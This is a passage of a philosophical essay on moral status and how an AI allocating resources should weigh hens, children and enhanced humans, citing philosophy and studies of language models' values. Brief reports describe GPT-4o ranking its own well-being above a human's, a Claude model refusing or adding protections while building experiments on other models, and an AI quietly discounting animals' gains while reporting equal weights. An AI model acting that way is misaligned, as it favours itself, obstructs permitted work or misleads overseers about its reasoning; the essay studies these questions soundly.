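The best-known reason for stopping at 1 comes from Allen Buchanan's 2009 paper *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, which treats personhood as a threshold. A being is a person once it can reason about what to do and take part in mutual accountability, in which people give each other reasons and hold each other to them. All persons have the same status, however well they do these things. *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (McMahan 2009) quotes Buchanan's view that making a person more rational would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

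Buchanan points out that people already differ much in how well they reason, and that we aren't tempted to rank them for it. He also argues that the ability to respond to reasons changes how others may treat a being. For example, they should persuade it instead of manipulating it, and can hold it responsible for what it does. He finds it hard to see how more of this ability could make as important a difference.

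If he is right, the hens can have a low weight while the enhanced adult stays at 1, and the AI heats the house. The threshold doesn't by itself protect the children or the impaired adult, who may not reach it. A range can also have an upper limit as well as a lower one, so anyone who relies on Rawls's range property needs a reason why the enhanced adult is still inside it.

### Whether there could be a second threshold

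Stan Husi makes this point in *Are we truly equal?*, a University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee article about his work. Someone who argues that people are equals because their rationality exceeds some level x must also show that exceeding a higher level y makes no difference, and that no similar quality, such as intelligence, also matters.

Husi doubts that even people alive today are moral equals, and says he would save Gandhi from a sinking ship before Hitler. The example is weak evidence that capacities affect moral status, because what the two men did can explain the choice. Husi also stresses that his view gives no support to racism, since race has nothing to do with whatever might matter morally. His point about y challenges Buchanan but doesn't refute him, because it doesn't show that a second threshold exists.

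The philosopher Thomas Douglas has explained why the equality of people today can't settle whether enhanced humans would count for more. Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, borrows his distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Above a strong threshold, no improvement affects status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements don't affect it, but very large ones might. Similarly, students in a language school's intermediate class vary in how much Spanish they know, but one who learned enough would move to the advanced class. If all the differences between ordinary people are moderate, their equality is consistent with both kinds of threshold, and nobody has yet met a person whose abilities would let us test which kind applies.

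Buchanan also doubts that there is a higher status, because nobody can say what it would require. Agar thinks we should expect this difficulty, because if the status depends on a way of reasoning, anyone who fully understood that way of reasoning could use it and would already have the status. Similarly, someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of its proof. Agar recommends deferring to sincere beings who reason better than we do, just as he accepts better mathematicians' word that 0.999… equals 1.

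He expects such beings to recognise a higher status because there are already three levels, occupied by rocks, sentient animals and persons. Practical reasoning can improve without limit, which leaves plenty of room for a fourth. But three cases are a small sample, and they don't form a single series. A sheep differs from a rock because it has feelings, and a person differs from a sheep because they can reason about what to do. Neither step shows whether a being that already reasons would gain a higher status by reasoning much better.

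McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of the abilities people already have would not make enhanced humans count for more, so he looks for a difference in kind. Human self-consciousness seems to have emerged from improvements to abilities found in animals, and further improvements could produce another new capacity. Enhanced people might have free will in a strong sense that many philosophers think humans lack. Or they might experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on those states from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us.

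McMahan says that these speculations prove nothing, but they show that ordinary people can describe some candidates for a higher status. They also suggest that a designer should ask for evidence of more than a faster mind or a better memory before raising the farm adult's weight. A second threshold would also face the objection that *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* raises against the first, since somebody just below it would have almost the same abilities as somebody just above it but a lower status.

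### Respect or interests

The philosopher David DeGrazia replied to Buchanan in 2012 by comparing two models of moral status. On the Respect Model, animals have some moral status, but persons have a higher status because of abilities such as rationality and accountability. The Interests Model is a unitarian view, where only differences in interests, abilities and circumstances justify different treatment.

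DeGrazia tests the Respect Model by imagining "post-persons", the usual term in this debate for people enhanced so much that they might have a higher status than ours. Terrill (2022), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, lists their advantages. They are impartial whenever they should be, judge correctly under stress, seldom act against their better judgement and can work out the consequences of their choices. Compared with them, ordinary people are haphazard moral agents. DeGrazia argues that if the gap between dogs and people gives people a higher status, post-persons would have about as much reason to claim a higher status than ours.

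A defender of Buchanan's threshold can answer that people are accountable and dogs aren't. DeGrazia replies that accountability comes in degrees, since a trained dog comes when called and a small child can learn not to hit others. Buchanan doesn't accept the dog example. He also argues that if every increase in accountability raises status, ordinary people aren't equals either, and if only a large increase does, DeGrazia should say where the second threshold is. That is a reasonable request, but nobody has said exactly where the first threshold is either.

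DeGrazia tentatively prefers the Interests Model, partly because it doesn't rank post-persons above people. Douglas replies that the model gives ordinary people little protection, because beings with more or stronger interests would still have larger claims. Like Nozick's utility monster, the enhanced adult could get the heating even with a weight of 1, if they gained enough from it. The Interests Model does avoid giving extra weight to a gain that is already large.

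Terrill goes further than DeGrazia and argues that supporters of the Respect Model must grant post-persons a higher status. They hold that beings deserve respect according to the sophistication of their minds, and post-persons would have the most sophisticated minds. Ordinary people would have rudimentary abilities by comparison, so they would have only partial status, as animals do now.

However, Terrill defines post-persons as radically enhanced people who have a higher status, so Buchanan can agree that such beings would deserve more respect and still deny that any amount of enhancement would produce one. Terrill replies that the commitment comes from the Respect Model's own principles, but this depends on treating sophistication as relative. If people have full status because they can reason and answer for what they do, they don't lose that ability when someone better at it arrives. Terrill's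 argument works against supporters of the model who rank beings by sophistication, but not against those who only ask whether a being can respond to reasons.

### Whether enhancement could lower status

*Weak transhumanism* notes that writers often expect radical enhancement to change moral status, usually by raising it, and mentions Buchanan and Gray as exceptions. Gray thinks enhancement would lower moral status, and proposes that the more easily a being can be harmed, the more protection and the higher status it should have. Future technology might let people control their own mental states, for example by using light to switch particular brain cells on and off. Someone who could turn off pain, fear and humiliation would be less vulnerable than unenhanced people.

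In Gray's main example, a patient needs an organ, and there are willing donors at two hospitals, only one of which uses anaesthetics. The patient's doctors should choose the donor at that hospital, who will suffer less. Gray compares that donor to an enhanced person, who could block the pain without drugs. Gray would also let ordinary people board the lifeboats of a sinking ship first, since enhanced passengers could drown without terror or pain. The enhanced passengers may also have experienced more in the same number of years.

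These cases show that it matters how much someone would suffer, which a unitarian already accepts. Anaesthetics don't lower a donor's moral status. If an enhanced donor's pain control failed, the operation would hurt them as much as anyone else, and the reason for choosing them would disappear. The comparison already includes their reduced pain, so lowering their weight as well would count it twice. On the farm, an enhanced adult who could switch off the feeling of cold might gain nothing from a warm house. The house's score would fall from 43 to 39 without any change in weights, and the laboratory's would stay the same. The lifeboat case also leaves out the very good future that the enhanced passengers might lose by dying.

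Gray's proposal also has an awkward consequence for animals, which are in many ways more vulnerable than people. Gray answers that their inner lives are probably much less rich, so they may be unable to feel the deepest kinds of sadness and loss. Gray would accept raising their status if they turned out to be more susceptible to such pain. This is consistent, but it means the view can't by itself justify a low weight for hens.

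### What a higher status would permit

Even if enhanced humans had a higher status, it would not be obvious what that entitled them to. It might give them a stronger claim to benefits such as heat or medicine, or more protection from being sacrificed for others. It might also allow them, or an AI acting for them, to sacrifice ordinary people. Writers often conflate these consequences, but each needs a separate argument.

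McMahan thinks nobody is completely inviolable, since most people would accept killing one innocent person if this were the only way to save enough others from murder. If about 1,000 is enough when everyone involved is an ordinary person, he finds it plausible that it could take 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing one "supra-person", his term for someone whose mental abilities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of any animal. He also finds it plausible that killing one ordinary person could be justified to save as few as 950 or 900 supra-persons.

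The figure of 1,100 gives supra-persons extra protection, while the figure of 950 makes it easier to justify sacrificing an ordinary person to save them. A designer could accept the extra protection and still hold that an ordinary person's right to life is as strong as before. McMahan also assumes that supra-persons would live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being, so saving 950 of them might prevent as much loss as saving 1,000 ordinary people, even if both groups had the same moral status.

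Agar worries more about people being sacrificed for others' benefit than about emergencies. We don't allow lethal medical experiments on people, however useful the results. This may be because people can reason, or because no one involved has a higher status than they do. Only the first explanation would still hold in a world with post-persons. Agar favours the second because beings of higher status already seem free to use those below them. People feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. If the second explanation is right, post-persons could be allowed to experiment on us, and our close relation to them might make us ideal subjects.

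But the monkey experiments support this conclusion only if they are justified, which their critics deny. If they are justified because monkeys can't reason as people can, they don't support experiments on humans. So the higher status of others doesn't by itself make it permissible to sacrifice ordinary people. We would also have to assume that our protection depends on having the highest status.

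A stronger claim to benefits follows more directly, at least if status means how much a being's interests count. Agar notes that doctors wouldn't treat a monkey with Parkinson's disease before a human patient, even if research on monkeys had produced the treatment. Only this consequence matters on the farm, because the plans there only distribute heat. However, giving the enhanced adult a higher weight in a plain sum has all three effects, because the sum doesn't distinguish withholding a benefit from causing a harm. A designer who thinks enhanced people deserve only extra protection should leave e at 1 and add that protection as a separate rule.

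Moral status may not be a single scale. In the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011), the philosopher Ron Sandler describes status as the kind of consideration a being deserves, such as compassion or respect for its rights. If scientists altered mice so that ordinary handling distressed them, the mice would need gentler handling but their status would stay the same. If scientists gave chimpanzees the autonomy of adult humans, the chimpanzees would gain new rights. Sandler thinks a new status for humans is possible in principle but isn't sure which abilities would produce it.

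On this view, enhancing some people doesn't lower anyone else's status, because everyone else keeps the abilities they had. One commenter replied that scarce goods might still go to those with higher status. Sandler agrees that ordinary people's shares could shrink, but compares this to population growth, which also leaves less for each person and isn't wrong in itself. The comparison is imperfect because a larger population can still divide things equally, while a higher weight gives one person's gains priority over equal gains to others. In a weighted sum, only the ratios between weights matter, so raising the enhanced adult's weight to 1.27 has the same effect as cutting everyone else's by about a fifth.

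### Whether to create such beings

Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons. Even if they treated ordinary people exactly as morality required, post-persons' needs would come first, and ordinary people could lose a great deal. Nobody has a duty to create beings with such needs, so we can avoid the problem by not creating them. He compares the risk to that of climate change, where a moderate chance of a very bad outcome is reason enough to act.

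In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) replies that Agar's evidence comes from a world where people often mistreat animals. If post-persons never mistreated us, the right comparison would be a world where people treated animals only in justified ways. Animals might be no worse off there than in a world without people, especially if morality required people to compensate them for any harm.

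Douglas adds that the good lives of post-persons could outweigh the harm to everyone else. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world of only animals. People would make the animals' lives worse but would often have rich and fulfilling lives, and Douglas doesn't think adding them would clearly be wrong. Those who became post-persons could also benefit from the change. These are good reasons to doubt that creating post-persons must be wrong, but in the observer example, humans are judging whether their own existence justifies the harm to other animals.

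### Judging our own case

McMahan considers the view that a single threshold separates all animals from all humans and enhanced beings, and that everyone above it is equal. This view favours ordinary people, since it ranks them above every other species but not below enhanced beings. McMahan calls it "too congenial to be true" and suspects that people hold it out of self-interest, conceit or favouritism.

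This suspicion is a reason to trust our intuitions less, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Enhanced people would have a similar interest in believing that they mattered more, so Agar's advice to defer to them is safe only if they are unusually impartial as well as clever. Sincerity wouldn't be enough, since biased people are usually sincere. Ordinary people's belief that they outrank hens is as convenient as their belief that nobody could outrank them, so a designer who discounts one because of bias should discount the other too.

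Terrill suggests that people who fear being outranked should strengthen protections for all sentient beings now. Enhanced people might not follow rules we made. But an AI that already refuses to sacrifice hens for human comforts would be following a rule that also protects ordinary humans, whatever their rank.

### Which views fit together

The table gives five combinations of weights for the hens and the enhanced adult. Everyone else on the farm has a weight of 1. The weights 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5 are only illustrations.

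| Hens | Enhanced adult | What would justify the combination | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Status depends only on sentience | Barn |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | Status rises with ability, or has a second threshold | Laboratory |
| 0.3 | 1 | A difference in kind separates persons from hens, and no such difference separates enhanced people from other persons | House |
| 1 | 1.5 | Status depends on something that only the enhanced adult has | Barn |
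| 0.3 | 0.5 | One feature lowers the hens' status and a different one lowers the enhanced adult's | House |

*Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism* tentatively supports the basis for equal weights. It argues that equality needs a property that doesn't depend on having enough of something, and suggests the capacity for conscious experience. Hens, children and enhanced adults would then all be equals. McMahan's example of free will could lead to the odd-looking combination of full weight for hens and extra weight for the enhanced adult, if free will were the only ability that raised status and ordinary humans lacked it.

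Most people probably favour a low weight for hens and equal weight for all persons. These views are consistent if Buchanan is right that the ability to respond to reasons is a difference in kind. But if hens get a weight of 0.3 because they have less of some ability, then an enhanced adult who has more of it should get more than 1, unless there is a reason why further increases stop mattering.

A designer who is unsure about that reason may still end up heating the laboratory. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the enhanced adult's weight is 1 and a 40% chance that it is 1.7, with ordinary adults at 1 in both cases. The enhanced adult's average weight is then 1.28. With the hens at 0.3, the laboratory narrowly outweighs the house, even though the AI thinks it more likely than not that all persons count equally.

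## The weights that people and AI models apply in practice

A designer who finds none of these theories convincing could survey people about how much each being should count and give the AI their answers. Psychologists have asked such questions for years, mostly about whose life to save. Researchers now ask language models the same questions, and also test what the models do when sparing an animal means giving something up.

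### How people weigh humans and animals

In 2021 the psychologist Matti Wilks and colleagues asked adults and children which of two sinking boats they would save, one carrying humans and the other carrying dogs or pigs. The numbers ranged from one human against 100 animals to one animal against 100 humans. Most adults chose to save one human over 100 animals. Children aged five to nine favoured humans much less. Many valued a dog's life as highly as a person's, and a majority chose to save ten pigs over one human. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) later compared language models with 224 of these adults and 249 of these children, all American.

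The answers imply weights. Someone who saves one human over 100 pigs counts a pig's life as less than a hundredth of a human's, while someone who saves ten pigs over one human counts it as more than a tenth. On the farm, the barn would score 13.4 if a hen's weight were 0.01 and 17 if it were 0.1, both far below the house's 43. But a human usually loses more by dying than a pig does, so choices between their lives reflect the size of the loss as well as the weight. The farm table already records the size of each gain, so an AI that used 0.01 as a hen's weight would count the difference in size twice.

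In a 2022 study, the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues sought to separate the effect of cognitive capacity from that of species. They asked 296 Americans whether a human or a chimpanzee should get the only dose of a life-saving medicine. Each patient was described as having either high or low cognitive capacity, and all could suffer equally. The instructions stressed that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had identical abilities. Participants favoured the human in every such pairing, even when the chimpanzee was more capable. When both patients were human, participants only slightly favoured the more capable one.

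Capacity therefore explains only part of why people put humans first. In related experiments by the same group, many participants thought that every species should favour its own members, so a chimpanzee would be right to save another chimpanzee. Others thought humans were simply worth more. The first view is a form of loyalty to one's own species, so it gives no guidance to an AI that acts for several species at once.

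The Moral Machine, an online game that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Players chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should hit, and some of the possible victims were dogs and cats. Sparing humans over pets was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing more lives and sparing the young. The preference for humans over pets was weaker in a group of countries that includes much of Latin America. Players also spared dogs slightly more often than human criminals, so their weights reflected what they thought someone deserved as well as species. The players were volunteers, many of them young men, so they don't represent humanity as a whole.

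### What language models answer

Jotautaitė and colleagues gave seven language models from 2024 and 2025 the same dilemmas, asking each question 50 times. In the boat dilemmas, the models nearly always chose to save one human over any number of animals, more consistently than adults did. The chimpanzee dilemmas suggest that the models were weighing cognitive capacity rather than species. When the human and the chimpanzee had equal capacities, every model answered that it was equally right to save either. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five models favoured it and two stayed neutral. Most models also favoured the more capable of two humans, much more strongly than people did.

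The models may therefore give weight to cognitive capacity rather than species, and save the humans in the boats because humans usually have more capacity. Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest this only tentatively, because their questions drew attention to capacity, and the models might have responded the same way if the questions had drawn attention to some irrelevant feature.

If the interpretation is right, the impaired adult on the farm has more to fear from a model's weights than from people's. People would probably discount the hens and count all ten humans about equally, so the AI would heat the house. A model that discounted the children and the impaired adult along with the hens could heat the laboratory instead, as happened in the earlier example when their shared weight fell below 0.53. (A choice about whom to rescue shows who comes first but not by how much, so it can't tell us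 whether a model's weights would really be that low.)

Other results fit human custom better than cognitive capacity. The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket, and kept 1,003 after checking them by hand. On average, 17 models classified 86% of these statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34% as morally wrong. The share classified as wrong was highest for statements about fur (49%) and lowest for those about meat (28%). In another test, four models had to continue sentences about killing or eating an animal. They went along with 59.4% of the sentences about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. Pigs and dogs are on the same level of Kagan's hierarchy, so a difference between their minds can hardly explain why the models treated them differently.

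The models probably learned these habits from human writing. According to *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022), their training text prizes "higher" mental abilities and, even more, tends to deny that animals have minds. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), Kim, Street and colleagues asked three small models to rate how much of a mind various things have, from 0 to 10. The models gave animals an average of 4.04, while 500 people gave them 6.25.

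A low estimate of animals' minds can act as a discount before anyone sets a weight. If an AI shrank the hens' gains in the same proportion, it would record 1.3 for each hen instead of 2. The barn would then score about 39, and the AI would heat the house while truthfully reporting that it gives every being a weight of 1.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure models' weights directly. They made models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or a different number in another. From these choices they estimated how much utility a model assigns to N lives of a given kind, using the curve

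U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where a is how much the model responds to numbers and b is how highly it ranks that kind of life to begin with. The exchange rate is the ratio of numbers at which two curves give the same utility. When a is the same for both, one life of the higher-ranked kind is worth e^(d/a) of the other, where d is the difference in b. With a equal to 1 and d equal to 2.3, for example, one life is worth about ten.

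The researchers proposed using this method for countries, animal species and particular individuals. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, though presumably nobody at OpenAI chose either of these valuations.

The method gave models no way to call two outcomes equal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that when the comparison was repeated for 11 countries with "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Without that option, it again ranked some countries above others. Mazeika and colleagues partly allow for indifference by presenting each pair in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as neutral. But the formula can still exaggerate a slight leaning, because *a* is small when a model hardly responds to numbers, and even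 a small *d* then produces an extreme exchange rate.

It is also unclear whether these rankings affect anything else a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the measurements with seven newer models and included animal species. The rankings were consistent and predicted about 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries and other texts for a competition, and told each model that if it won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low.

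Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the texts written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. When the researchers instead told the models to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting texts 76.8% of the time. The models evidently don't write better for outcomes they rank higher. But an AI that allocates a heating budget chooses directly between outcomes, as the models did in the original questions, so the same leanings could still affect who gets heat.

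Asking a model for numbers may not produce stable weights either. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' estimates of what a person would pay were consistent with each other. Someone who would pay $10 for one item and $6 for another, for instance, should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $4. The paper concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. An AI that asked a language model what a warm night is worth to a hen might get a different weight if it worded the question differently.

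### Paying to spare an animal

In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine language models each control two tractors harvesting corn. The pasture contains nine farm animals, such as pigs and chickens, and nine wild ones, such as boars and opossums, along with rocks and hay bales. When something blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model must choose whether to drive on, swerve, or go all the way round the pasture. Driving over an animal or a bale carries no fuel penalty, while swerving to spare it usually uses 2 units of fuel. The penalty for hitting a rock is 10 units, and all the models avoided almost every rock, so they understood the penalties.

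Each model played 30 shifts with a briefing that listed morality among its team's scoring criteria but did not define it or mention animals. Most models also played 30 comparable shifts without that criterion. The table shows how often the models drove over an animal in their path.

| Model | With the moral criterion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
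| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | No comparable run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models gave up little by swerving. No tractor ran out of fuel, and GPT-5.6 Terra, which killed only three animals in 30 shifts, also harvested more of its own farm's corn than any other model. In about 22% of swerves, the model gave up nothing. Without the moral criterion, three models drove over every animal they met, presumably including those they could have avoided without giving anything up. Giving the animals any weight above zero would have made them swerve in those cases.

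A low kill rate isn't always evidence of concern for animals. GPT-5.6 Sol also avoided 99% of the hay bales, to keep from damaging them. Terra flattened 70% of the bales, so its record with animals is better evidence that it treated them differently from objects.

Brazilek and colleagues also varied how much fuel swerving used. Claude Sonnet 5 killed 17% of animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used 8. Terra also killed more animals as swerving used more fuel, but still spared about 95% at the highest amount. Across all the amounts tested, fuel use clearly affected the behavior of four of six models. An agent that gave animals some limited weight would behave this way.

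But the weight would have to depend on the wording of the briefing. Four bullet points about how the tractor works, which never mention animals, raised Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4% to 39%. Neutral text of the same length had no such effect. Turning off Haiku 4.5's step-by-step reasoning raised its rate from 4.5% to 94.3%, even with the moral criterion. When the briefing said that the treatment of animals would affect the score, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 had kill rates below 1%.

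All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. They also hit boars more often than pigs. Domestic pigs descend from wild boars and have much the same minds, so weighting by capacity can't explain that difference. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. That would be a reason to count the pig's value to the farmer, but it has no bearing on how much the pig's own life matters.

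We can't tell from the HarvestBench results how a model would treat animals in other tasks. *TAC*, short for Travel Agent Compassion, contains 12 booking tasks in which the most obvious choice exploits animals and the customer never mentions their welfare. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on TAC and worst on HarvestBench. TAC tests whether a model notices a harm that nobody has pointed out, while HarvestBench names the animal and states what must be given up to spare it. An AI working on a farm would need to notice unmentioned harms and also weigh the ones it is told about.

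### Concern that grows with model size

Something like weighting by capacity also appears in how one AI treats others. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to build experiments on other language models that could harm those models if they have any welfare. One involved falsely promising a model that money would go to a charity of its choice.

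The researchers named 66 models as subjects. Claude tended to voice more concern about the welfare of subjects with more parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The rank correlation was 0.86, where 1 would mean that concern and size put the subjects in exactly the same order. Claude was also more likely to refuse or add protections when the subject was larger, with a correlation of 0.81.

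This only suggests capacity weighting, because size isn't the same as capacity. Once the researchers knew a subject's size, neither its score on a standard knowledge test nor Claude's estimate of that score helped them predict Claude's concern. The objection to neuron counts also applies to parameter counts.

Claude's comments also suggest doubt about sentience more than a lower weight. It wrote of one small model that "the odds of morally significant suffering are genuinely low".

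Claude's treatment of other models also depended on their names. In a test about sharing resources, Claude helped GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, but helped Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%. Cassel and colleagues don't claim that concern for welfare caused any of this behaviour. Claude might be imitating how people treat each other.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, would give all 66 models a weight of zero. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he argues that AIs feel nothing and that developers must not train them to act as if they did.

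### Developers' stated policies

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which sets out the values the company wants them to have. The document lists the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings among the things Claude should weigh, but doesn't specify how much weight each should get. It also separates those whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should consider, which is close to the distinction between a being's say and its standing. On the farm, the owner would be in the first group and the hens at most in the second.

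Leaving out weights fits the general approach of Askell and colleagues, who mostly prefer good judgement to strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. They accept that this makes a model's behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. This is a serious drawback for the hens. A list without numbers is compatible with a weight of 0.1 or 1, so nobody could use it to show that an AI was wrong to leave the barn cold.

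The list does rule out a weight of zero, so the HarvestBench results are awkward for Anthropic. Haiku 4.5 drove over 98.4% of animals when the briefing didn't mention morality, but it was released before the January document, so it isn't a fair test of the current policy. Sonnet 5 reached 99% in a similar run, but with its reasoning effectively switched off. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the document.

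According to *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists risk to non-human welfare as a systemic risk. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the code. Listing this risk doesn't settle how much human comfort a developer should give up to reduce it.

### Whether learned weights have authority

AI designers have good reasons to learn weights from people. Philosophers disagree about the right weights, and designers have no special claim to decide for everyone else. Averaging many judgements can also cancel out individual quirks. If an AI will pick up weights from its training anyway, it seems better for someone to choose them deliberately.

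Mazeika and colleagues tried a version of this, training a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a language model simulated six citizens with profiles drawn from United States census data. Real assemblies would be better, since the simulated citizens' views were only a model's estimate of what Americans think. But a real assembly would also exclude hens, and its members would have an interest in giving hens' preferences little weight, for example because most people buy eggs.

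If enhanced adults became the majority and an AI learned its weights by surveying them, they might give ordinary humans a weight of 0.01. Ordinary humans would hardly accept that weight just because the survey was large and well run. They would point out that the respondents stood to gain from it, and the hens' proxy could say the same about a survey of humans.

The conflict of interest is a more serious problem than the hens' absence. No hen will ever take part in setting weights, so if participation were necessary, a weight of 1 would have no more authority than a weight of 0.01. Infants take no part in making the laws that protect them, and few people think those laws lack authority for that reason. Designers can reduce the conflict of interest by giving more attention to the judgements of people who don't profit from the animals in question, asking about equal pains instead of lives,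 and letting an independent proxy challenge the results.

Even then, people's answers would vary with age and culture. The children in the boat study would give animals far more weight than the adults would. This suggests that adults learn part of their preference for humans from the society around them, though the children aren't necessarily right. People also learn good moral views as they grow up, and some of the children may just have liked dogs. An AI that permanently adopted today's adult weights would make it harder for that society to change its views.

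Survey results are still useful as evidence of what people will tolerate. If the farm's residents would switch off any AI that heated the barn, the AI's designer needs to know that, because the hens would then gain nothing from a weight of 1. But a survey taken before women could vote would have shown that men would resist counting women's votes, and that was no reason to think women's votes should count for less.

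## Giving more say to the competent or the most affected

A pilot decides where a damaged plane will land, but the pilot's life counts no more than a passenger's. An AI could likewise count every being's interests in full and still give some beings more say over a decision. Some might deserve more say because they judge better, or because the decision affects them more.

### Extra votes for the educated

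In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill makes the classic case for giving better judges more votes. He argues that everyone with an interest in a decision should have a voice, though not necessarily an equal one. When two people disagree about something that concerns them both, one has to give way, and Mill thinks it should be the one who understands less. He would give two or more votes to university graduates, members of the professions, and people who had succeeded for about three years in jobs such as foreman or banker. Poor people could earn the same votes by passing a voluntary examination.

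Mill holds that educated people must never have enough extra votes to outvote everyone else, because they could then pass laws for their own benefit. So the enhanced adult on the farm could have several votes, but not enough to outvote the other nine humans together. Mill also holds that if a matter affects only one person, that person decides, however unwise they are.

Most of Mill's argument is about whose judgement is better, but he also refers to people "whose opinion, and even whose wish" deserves more consideration. The claim about wishes goes much further. A banker may know better than a labourer how much money a tax will raise, but that is no reason to care more about what the banker wants to spend it on.

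The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he first argued only that uninformed voters should choose to abstain, and later that they should not be allowed to vote. Brennan compares voters to jurors, who also impose their decisions on other people. It would be unjust to punish a defendant based on the verdict of a jury that ignored the evidence.

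### The best voting weights

Mill doesn't say exactly how many extra votes competence should bring, but there is a precise answer for one special case. Suppose a group has to choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Everyone wants the correct answer, and the voters make their mistakes independently. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that the group is most likely to be right if each voter has a voting weight of

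log(p / (1 − p))

where p is that voter's chance of being right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) sets out the theorem and its assumptions.

Using natural logarithms, a voter who is right 90% of the time has a voting weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five of the weaker voters have a combined weight of 2.03 and six have 2.43, so the strong voter outvotes five of them but not six. If two answers start out equally likely, the strong voter's vote makes one nine times as likely as the other, while a weaker voter's vote makes it 1.5 times as likely. Five weaker votes for the same answer multiply its odds by about 7.6, which is less than nine, and six multiply them by about 11.4. The weights are logarithms of these multipliers, so adding weights is equivalent to multiplying odds.

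Less accurate voters can still improve a group's decisions. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) discusses an example from Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman, in which two strong voters are right 90% of the time and three weak voters are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following one strong voter. If each strong voter has three times the voting weight of a weak one, the group is right 92.7% of the time. The weak voters then affect the result only when the strong voters disagree, and in those cases their majority is right more often than a coin toss would be.

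The formula also gives a weight of zero to a voter who is right half the time, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes. A voter who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the group counts each of their votes as a vote for the opposite answer. If a group mistakes a voter who is right 90% of the time for one who is right 99% of the time, it gives that voter a weight of 4.60 instead of 2.20, enough to outvote eleven of the weaker voters.

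### When voters want different things

The theorem assumes that the voters share a goal, and its weights can give very bad results when they don't. Suppose the farm's ten humans vote on whether to heat the laboratory or the house, and the AI sets their voting weights by testing how much they know about heating. The enhanced adult is right 95% of the time and gets a weight of 2.94. The six ordinary adults are right 60% of the time and have a combined weight of 2.43. The children and the impaired adult do no better than chance, so their votes have zero weight. If everyone votes for the plan that is best for them, the enhanced adult's vote for the laboratory beats the other nine votes for the house.

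The six adults who voted for the house didn't make a mistake, but the formula treats the conflict of interests as an error and settles it in favour of whoever knows most about boilers. The method described earlier for scoring paid workers' reliability also treats conflicts of interests as errors.

A designer could keep the benefit of expertise by having the AI weight people by competence when it asks how warm each building would get, and then add up everyone's gains without regard to competence. But the enhanced adult might exaggerate how well the laboratory's boiler works, so the AI should compare past forecasts with what happened. It should also check whether people's answers are independent, because if all six ordinary adults rely on the same neighbour's advice, their agreement is little better evidence than the neighbour's opinion alone.

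### Estlund's objection

Some political questions do seem to have better and worse answers, so the conflict of interests doesn't completely rule out epistocracy. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, the philosopher David Estlund (2003) raises a different objection. He accepts that a well-educated population tends to govern itself more wisely, but denies that this justifies extra votes for the educated where only some people are educated, because that group may have other features that make its judgement worse. For example, its members might be mostly rich and see politics from the point of view of the rich.

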